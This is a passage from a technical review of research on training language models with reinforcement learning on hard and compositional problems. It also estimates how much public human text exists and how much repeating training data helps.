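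They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of RL to keep improving on problems that already produce rewards instead of finding rewards on new ones. All problems share the same weights, so frequent updates from easy problems can move the model away from what a hard problem requires. To isolate the effect, they trained the model on two problems, one easy and one hard. An unrelated easy problem greatly delayed success on the hard one, but a closely related easy problem was less harmful.

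This may explain the different result in Blocksworld. A long Blocksworld plan uses the same moves as a short one, so practice on short plans directly raises the chance of completing a long one. Two competition problems may have little in common beyond general habits of careful reasoning, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had. Schedules also remove the easy tasks over time, whereas Qu and colleagues kept them in the training data.

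Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding varied wording and loosening the limit on updates from rare successes. Both changes made the output increasingly random without making many more problems solvable. They also tried rewarding the model when at least one attempt in a group succeeded, but this still gives nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

### Learning from problems the model never solves

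A model can fail a problem many times in a row and still have a nonzero pass rate. If its pass rate is 1%, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 64 attempts, and a 28% chance of failing all of its first 128. Ordinary RL therefore makes some progress even on sets of "unsolved" problems. In Qu and colleagues' set, about 6% of the problems began to produce rewards after enough training. For the rest, researchers give the model temporary help so that some attempts succeed, then test it without the help.

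#### Partial solutions

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, uses the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. For each hard problem, they look for the shortest opening that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. If no opening works, they use a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model itself writes everything after the hint, so it is never trained to copy the human's text.

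Learning to finish a solution helps with the original problem because the model then only has to reach a point similar to the end of the hint. Qu and colleagues argue that models reach such a point partly by going back over earlier steps as they reason. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

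POPE solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than standard RL. With one attempt per problem, the model trained with POPE scored up to 58% on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, compared with 48% before training. Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions before RL worked less well, because the model either memorised them or lost its own way of reasoning without properly learning the human one.

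POPE still needs a written solution to every hard problem, but the solution can be short and in a style poorly suited to fine-tuning.

#### Simplified versions of the same question

The method in *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) requires only the final answer to each hard problem. A model rewrites every question in three easier forms: with four answer options, with ten options, and with part of the answer filled in. If the answer is 101, the prompt might show only the first digit. Each problem starts with four options and moves to the next form once the model being trained gets at least half its attempts right, ending with the original question.

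The researchers began with problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times. Given four options, the untrained model answered 33.8% of these correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. If it could identify some answers and guessed the others at random, it could identify about 12%, and roughly two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Many early rewards would then go to faulty reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers and tested it on the original questions. It improved more when the training format made guessing harder, solving 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly hidden answers.

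The table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO on problems that had defeated the model 64 times, and on three other tests.

| Model and training | Unsolved problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: none | 0.0 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-4B: GRPO | 6.4 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B: Cog-DRIFT | 10.1 | 51.7 | 40.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: none | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 |
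| Llama-3.2-3B: GRPO | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: Cog-DRIFT | 8.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 23.3 |

The Llama result is clearer evidence that simplification made the problems learnable, because GRPO alone produced no improvement. For Qwen, GRPO alone produced more than half of the improvement on unsolved problems. On other tests, simplification brought a clear gain on GPQA but none on AIME 2025.

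Chen and colleagues also found that many "unsolved" problems were faulty. Some questions were incomplete or referred to a missing figure, and some answer keys were wrong. Of 8,922 problems that Qwen had failed 64 times, they kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, usually gave the listed answer. This filter also removes sound problems that GPT-5.4 can't solve, so it would help little with problems at the limit of what the strongest models can do.

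#### Warm-ups with worked examples

A warm-up is an early phase of training that raises the pass rate above zero before the model has to solve problems without help. According to Chen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) made previously unsolvable problems learnable by combining staged warm-ups with a curriculum and the reuse of past attempts.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) helps a model early in training by adding solved examples to its prompts. At the start, half of the prompts contain two examples each, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The researchers start at half because the model did worse when examples appeared more or less often.

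Their most demanding test was Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on Q text but solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% passed every test. When training included worked examples, 80.9% were valid and 26.3% passed every test. The reward gave partial credit for each test passed, and ordinary GRPO seems to have taught the model mostly to write code that runs.

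Worked examples can also lower scores. When Agashe and colleagues used a different RL algorithm on five reasoning puzzles, the examples raised the score on word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered it on matrix operations from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### Whether RL adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k measures whether the model can solve the problem at all.

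RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its average pass@128 is above 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model solves the first problem much more reliably, but pass@128 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

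Yue and colleagues (2025) are the best-known proponents of roughly this view of RL. Chen and colleagues summarise their position as the claim that RL mainly improves pass@1 without increasing pass@k. On this view, the model could have found the same solutions before RL if given more attempts, and pretraining sets the limit of what it can do.

One reply, which Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested, is that RL can create new skills by combining old ones. Another is that a high pass@k doesn't prove that a model can reason its way to an answer. Chen and colleagues point out that even a model with random weights would eventually produce every correct answer if k were large enough. Guessing can also succeed at much smaller values of k, since 16 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time. Li and Liu avoid part of this problem in distinguishing elicitation from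 capability creation, because they count only what a model can produce within a practical number of attempts.

Some newer results show gains in pass@k as well. Qu and colleagues report a pass@16 of up to 83% on the 2025 competitions, compared with 77% before training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Cog-DRIFT raised Qwen's pass@128 by 3.3 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and by 2.0 points on GPQA. With Parashar and colleagues' schedules, a small Qwen model reached a pass@32 of 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% with ordinary GRPO. The AIME gains amount to one or two questions each.

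The same experiments partly support Yue and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on hard problems with ordinary GRPO, its pass@k on other tests fell below that of the untrained model. The improvements came from methods that added information. POPE supplied the opening of a human solution, and Cog-DRIFT supplied the answer options. Through RL, the model learned to solve problems without this help, but it did not discover the added information through its own attempts.

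In Blocksworld, by contrast, the model received no hints about the hard tasks. Practising on shorter versions of the same game raised the share of hard tasks it solved from zero to between a fifth and a third. Programs can generate unlimited shorter versions of Blocksworld, but most expert problems have no ready supply of easier ones that use the same steps.

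## From short problems to longer and combined ones

A Blocksworld puzzle gets harder as its plan needs more moves. Sums get harder with more digits, mazes with longer routes, and instructions with more operations to combine. Because these quantities can be counted, researchers can set the difficulty exactly. They can also generate as many problems as they want and check every answer with a program. They use these tasks to study length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems after training on shorter ones, and to test whether a model can combine skills it learned separately.

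### How errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 9 percentage points to accuracy on 10-step problems and 54 points on 100-step problems. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

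The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays the same as problems get longer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that it may fall because long problems can lead the model into situations that seldom occur in single-step practice. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 1% of the single-step examples but half of the steps in long problems. A model that always fails in this situation and never elsewhere scores 99% on single steps but 0.1% on 10-step problems.

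They also prove that, in general, the chance of failing a long problem is at most the single-step error rate times a coverage factor. This factor is larger when the problem has more steps or when its situations are rarer in the training data. If the single-step examples match those situations perfectly, the factor equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate per step would fail at most 10% of 10-step problems.

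Early work on longer problems used recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that the networks could solve larger mazes by running for longer. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have a fixed number of layers. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that transformers failed at multiplication as the numbers grew longer.

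### Training on answers to slightly longer problems

Other researchers have tried to improve length generalisation by changing the transformer's architecture or how it represents each digit's position. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) keeps a standard transformer and changes only its training data. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits also gets many 17-digit sums right. If it then trains on its own 17-digit answers, it may be able to answer 18-digit sums.

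In their main experiment, they trained a model with 14 million parameters on sums with each number written backwards, so that 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. The model can then start with the ones digit, as pupils do on paper, and needs only two digits and a carry at each step. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer may depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, the answer to 4999 + 5000 begins with 9, but the answer to 4999 + 5001 begins with 1.

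The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on 2 million sums of 1 to 16 digits with correct answers.
2. Have the model answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits.
3. Train it further on the original sums and its own answers, giving the newest answers half of the weight.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, although it never received a correct answer to a sum of more than 16 digits. Nobody checked or filtered its answers. The same method extended string copying and reversal from 10 characters to more than 120.

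This is surprising, because errors could multiply from round to round just as they do from step to step. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, only 43% of the original accuracy would be left. The model lost far less than that, apparently because it can learn the correct rule from mostly correct labels and treat the wrong ones as exceptions.

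Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels to find out how many the model could tolerate. Accuracy on the next length held up until the errors passed a threshold and then collapsed. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits, did more harm than random answers.

### What filtering prevents

On harder tasks, the method fails without a filter. Wrong answers at one length reduce accuracy at the next, so each round produces worse labels than the last. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They also retested the model on 19-digit sums that it had answered wrongly. Its accuracy on these sums fell over later rounds because it had trained on the wrong answers.

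A model trained on ordinary addition of up to 10 digits began to deteriorate after a few rounds. Many of its wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer that was clearly shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it works only where harder problems have longer answers.

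For multiplication, they added a vote among five models trained from different random starting points, keeping an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Separately trained models seldom make the same mistake, so agreement is good evidence that an answer is right.

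Without filtering, accuracy on multiplying two 6-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters it was nearly perfect, and by round 31 the models could multiply 9-digit numbers.

In the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues first trained models on routes of up to nine moves. Performance collapsed when they then lengthened the routes without filtering, but declined gradually when they enlarged the maps and kept the routes at nine moves. This difference fits the error formula, because a longer route adds steps to the answer, while a larger map only gives the model more to search.

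A vote among three models prevented both failures. It extended the routes to about 30 moves and kept more than 99.7% of the labels correct on larger maps. Voting worked about as well as a program that checked every move and the destination.

Two requirements limit the method's use. It needs a supply of problems only slightly harder than the last ones, but most expert subjects have no exact scale of difficulty. The model must also get some of the harder problems right from the start, and Lee and colleagues report that models trained on multiplication without written intermediate steps do not.

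Pretraining helps with the second requirement. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters extended their range on backwards addition in fewer rounds than the small model, and the 3-billion-parameter model did best. In this comparison, Lee and colleagues added several lengths per round and chose them by checking accuracy against correct answers, which would not be available for problems that nobody can solve.

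### Whether separate skills are enough

A longer sum repeats one skill, but many hard problems require several. If models could combine skills they learned separately, developers would need examples of each skill but not of every combination. This would greatly reduce the data needed, since 24 skills can form 331,776 four-step sequences.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about invented people. The model had memorised some facts about them in training and could find others only in the prompt. A combined question requires both kinds of fact. For example, to answer "What is the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor?", the model has to find out from the prompt who the editor is, then recall who the editor's partner is and what the partner does.

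They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on separate memory and prompt questions or on combined questions. The table shows its accuracy on combined test questions. A relation is a link between people or facts, such as "spouse" or "occupation".

| Fine-tuning | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
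| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Learning both skills separately did not teach the model to combine them well. Fine-tuning on combined questions, with about twice as many examples, worked much better on familiar relations but failed on unfamiliar ones. Another table in the study lists an even lower score for unfamiliar relations, 7.8%.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the models with RL on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its scores on all three kinds of test question. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less, as did models that had started with similar scores after fine-tuning on a small set of combined questions. The first model's improvement remained when it had 512 attempts at each question, so RL did more than make it more reliable.

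In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built problems from 24 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way. Each problem applies several functions in turn, and sometimes a later step uses the results of two earlier ones. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-step problems, then trained it with RL for 300 updates, either on single functions or on three-step combinations. They tested it on new four-step combinations.

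| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on three-step combinations | 42.6% |

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the functions from the RL data and then added them back in different ways. Training on exercises with those functions alone barely improved accuracy on longer problems that used them, but training on combinations that included them recovered much of the lost accuracy.

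He and colleagues compared single operations with sequences of operations on data structures (ways of storing data, such as lists and search trees). In one sequence, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. A mistake in the first step would make the later results wrong too.

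Qwen3-4B-Instruct received the same number of RL updates on either single operations or sequences of operations. Training problems were 5 to 10 long, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single insertions helped only slightly with long runs of insertions. When a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations helped little or not at all. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and kept or improved accuracy on single operations.

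The gap was widest on tasks that require working out several branches and merging the results. Every model was almost perfect on the single steps, but the one trained only on those steps scored nearly zero on larger tasks. In a small test of tool use, training on requests that need one function call likewise did not prepare the model well for requests that need several.

Sequences have an advantage in the comparison because each contains 5 to 10 operations, which gives the model more practice per problem. But extra practice can't explain the result for branching tasks, because accuracy on their single steps was already near its maximum.

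### Reconciling the studies of combined skills

In all three studies, training on separate skills alone left the model weak at combining them, and RL on combined examples produced the large gains. The groups' recommendations differ mostly because they concern different stages of training. Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching skills separately, but only in the fine-tuning that comes before RL, while the other two groups recommend combined examples.

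The studies also differ in what they count as a separate skill. Cheng and colleagues' memory questions and prompt questions already contain chains of two to five facts. A model fine-tuned on them learns to use the result of one step in the next, so during RL it only has to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. The single operations in He and colleagues' experiment involve no chaining, so the model has much more to learn during RL.

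The results for fine-tuning are harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on separate skills prepared models for RL better than fine-tuning on combined questions. Kong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on combined solutions worked better than fine-tuning on single functions, even when they tested the model on single functions.

Overlap between the fine-tuning and RL data may be the reason. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, RL worked best on combinations that had not appeared in fine-tuning and worst when fine-tuning had covered them all. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on combined questions, they drew the questions for both stages from the same set, which may have left RL little to add. Neither group tried the other's training method on its own task.

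Developers may not need many combined examples. After learning both skills separately, Cheng and colleagues' model improved significantly with only 50 combined questions. With less than a tenth of the combined training set, it matched the average score of a model fine-tuned on the whole set.

### Making harder problems by joining easy ones

Developers can also combine existing problems into new examples. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this to reuse problems that have become too easy. As a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the share it solved in every attempt rose to about 75%. Problems it always solves no longer produce updates, so only about 3,000 were still useful.

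Their method makes the second problem depend on the answer to the first. For example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the answer is 7, which the new problem calls X. The method then replaces the number 1 in the second problem with Y and adds a sentence defining Y as 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to find Y, but the final answer is still the known answer to the second problem, so no one has to write a new one. In principle, 12,000 problems can form almost 144 million ordered pairs, of which Xu and colleagues used about 199,000.

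They trained models on pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. The table shows the percentage of chains solved.

| Parameters | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

If errors on the three problems were independent, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain would mean that its accuracy per problem rose from 74% to 89%. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the linked wording, which was absent from the single-problem training data.

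Gains were smaller on ordinary tests, which have no linked wording. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% over six mathematics and science tests after training on pairs, compared with 28.1% after the same number of updates of ordinary RL. The 30-billion-parameter model gained more, from 29.2% to 39.7%, but its 29.2% after ordinary RL was unusually low, well below the 14-billion-parameter model's 37.5%.

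The dependence between the problems seems essential. When Xu and colleagues placed two problems side by side without linking them, the smallest model's average fell to 24.8%. When they gave the model the answer to the first problem, the average was 28.0%, no better than with ordinary RL. Only the final answer to a linked pair is rewarded, but the model almost never gets it right without solving the first problem, doing so in just 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed.

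Training on longer chains helped only after training on shorter ones. With sets of equal size, training on chains of three from the start gave a slightly lower average than training on pairs (29.8% versus 30.3%). Moving from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three raised the average to 36.4%, although this schedule also involved more training.

### Structures that stay hard

Two problems with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined this in the number puzzle Countdown. For example, one way to reach the target 16 from the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The usual way of generating these puzzles produces mostly additions, so the researchers chose the form of the expression first, then found numbers to fit it.

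Researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 75% and 45%.

The models also learned to use forms of arithmetic expression that were missing from training. Park and colleagues removed every puzzle based on A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. Before RL, the model could write such expressions but rarely did so for the right puzzle. After RL on the remaining puzzles, it used them correctly, first with three numbers and later with four.

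Some forms remained harder than others. The table shows how often the model's answer was correct when it used each form of four-number expression whose last operation is a division.

| Form | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal halves | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Longer part first | (A × B + C) / D | 77% | 83% |
| Longer part last | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

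Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the need to plan ahead. A model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing A before it writes the complicated expression in brackets. The effect is weaker in larger models. For subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with the longer part last than first.

Expressions with two equal halves were the easiest, even though they also require the model to merge two results. With four numbers, each half is a single operation and the whole expression is only two levels deep. He and colleagues found that branching tasks are the hardest, but their tasks are much larger, and the model has to retrieve results from much earlier in its solution.

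Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Among the two-part proofs they classified, the harder part came last in 35% of those used to fine-tune one theorem-proving model and 29% of those the model wrote after RL. They had no access to the pre-RL model, so the shift may have causes other than RL.

### What a model needs before RL can extend it

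None of these studies controlled what the model had learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) did so by training small models, with 100 million parameters each, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. The researchers knew exactly how many operations each problem required and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

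In their first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL to one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On problems from the pretraining range, RL made the models more reliable but did not increase the share they could solve within 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL with 11 to 14 operations increased that share by up to 42 percentage points. Before RL, the model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 or more.

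This result helps explain the dispute over whether RL adds ability. Studies would find little new ability when they test RL on standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, and more when they test it on artificial tasks slightly beyond the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

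Their second experiment changed the setting of the problems. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve long problems in that setting. At 1%, RL extended their ability there to 20-operation problems.

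Other results also suggest that RL does not easily teach a basic skill that a model lacks. When Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 functions out of fine-tuning but included them in RL, accuracy on new three-step combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when fine-tuning covered every function. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on sequences led to only modest gains on tasks that required a skill the training had not covered.

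Simple examples of a new subject may therefore be enough to prepare a model for RL on harder ones, but the model can still need many of them. If the 1% refers to tokens, it is about 100 million tokens of basic problems, for a model far smaller than those in commercial use. The experiment also changed only the setting of the problems and kept the arithmetic the same, so a subject with its own facts and methods would probably need more.

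## How much human text exists and how far repetition stretches it

Large language models learn basic skills in pretraining, mainly from human writing, and reinforcement learning (RL) seems to build on those skills. A developer who runs short of new text can train on the same text several times, which works well for a few passes and then stops helping.

### The stock of public text

The most widely used estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in June 2024. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation has three steps:

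1. **Count the text.** The researchers took Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these numbers gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.
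2. **Remove poor text.** Other groups had found that models learn more from web text after heavy filtering. From their results, Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of the text is worth using once duplicates are gone.
3. **Allow for repetition.** They multiplied the rest by 3 to 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

With middle values of 20% for the usable share and 3.9 for the repetition factor, the 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, the figure in the paper's forecast. Epoch AI's summary gives a repetition factor of 2 to 5, which leads to about 320 trillion. "Effective" tokens already include repeated passes, so multiplying the 300 trillion by another repetition factor would count repetition twice. The amount of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

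The number of web pages is the least certain input, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. As a check, the researchers also estimated how much text internet users produce. The result was 3,100 trillion tokens before filtering, which they treat as an upper bound because it includes private messages and closed platforms that search engines can't reach. Neither estimate accounts for publishers who forbid or charge for the use of their text.

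The estimate has grown mostly because of new findings about which text is usable and how many times it can be repeated. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that about half of good training data had to come from books, scientific papers and similar collections. Later work found that carefully filtered web text can be better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

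Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A year's output would be about as much text as Common Crawl holds before filtering.

### When training would use it up

Between 2010 and 2024, the training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, with Llama 3's at 15 trillion. At that growth rate, training sets would go from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about 3.4 years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of computing power and estimated a median date of 2028 for reaching that size, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

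It is hard to tell whether training sets have followed this trend. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used about 6 trillion and 11 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, well below the trend, but they are small models. Developers of the largest commercial models often don't disclose the figure, so Villalobos and colleagues had to infer it for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from estimates of computing power, which gave about 13 trillion tokens.

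Computing power, or compute, also gives a rough date of its own. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that training makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Under this rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Many developers use more tokens per parameter because a smaller model costs less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text is enough for a model with only 3 trillion parameters, so a training run of 5.4 × 10^27 operations uses all of it.

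According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table shows how many years after Grok 4 a single run would use all 300 trillion tokens.

| Growth in compute per year | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter |
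|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 5-fold | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 3.6-fold | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.4 | 2.6 |

At fivefold growth, the dates are the start of 2028 and the start of 2027. The last two rows allow for a slowdown. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose duration has increased 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to 3.6-fold. The leading companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI notes that their growth may come to depend on total chip production once they hold a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year.

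The size of the stock affects when text runs out less than its wide interval suggests. The compute needed for training rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would support a run 100 times as large as a stock of 100 trillion. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases a hundredfold in 2.9 years. Doubling the text would delay exhaustion by only about ten months.

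These dates are too early for two reasons. The calculation assumes that all compute goes to pretraining, but developers now spend some of it on RL. It also treats the text as exhausted once a single run uses all of it, but developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that doing so could improve models as much as scaling up compute by up to 100 times normally would, before progress levels off.

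### What a repeated token is worth

The allowance for repetition is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by the lead author of s1. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of text and the number of passes over it. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it had not seen.

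Training on the same data for up to four passes works almost as well as training on the same amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

To describe what happens with more passes, they started from the Chinchilla formula for loss:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

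N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with the effective data, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. If that percentage is 25%, five passes are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3.05 passes over new text. A smooth approximation of this sum gives their law:

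effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its best-fit value was 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table applies the law to 10 trillion tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Average value of a repeated token |
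|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 97% |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 91% |
| 8 | 80 | 66 | 80% |
| 16 | 160 | 106 | 64% |
| 40 | 400 | 152 | 36% |

The effective data can't exceed U × (1 + R*), or 164 trillion tokens in this example, however many passes the model makes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same law to compare how much two kinds of language model gain from repeated text.

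Muennighoff and colleagues applied similar reasoning to parameters, since extra parameters add little to a very large model when there is little text to train it on. Extra parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so the researchers recommended spending additional compute on both a larger model and more passes over the text, with the number of passes growing slightly faster. To test this, they trained a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends, making more passes over the same 25 billion tokens. It reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size trained with the same amount of compute.

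They also found that mixing in Python code had about the same effect as doubling the amount of English text, even on tests that involve only natural language.

### Too many passes

The law can't describe a model that gets worse with more training, because the effective data it calculates never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 of their 296 training runs, leaving out those in which extra passes or parameters had raised the loss. They excluded these runs because a developer can always stop training before the loss rises. But the law still predicts a gain where there is none, and it greatly underestimated the loss of models that deteriorated midway through training, such as those that made 44 passes. The figure of 152 trillion tokens for forty passes comes from this unreliable range.

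*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) proposes a different formula. It counts repeated tokens as if they were new but adds a penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training text at the expense of its predictions on other text:

penalty = P × (passes − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

P, δ, γ and κ are again fitted constants. The penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. In the experiments, each extra pass added more to the penalty than the last. Repeating text can therefore help at first and do harm later, once the penalty exceeds the gain.

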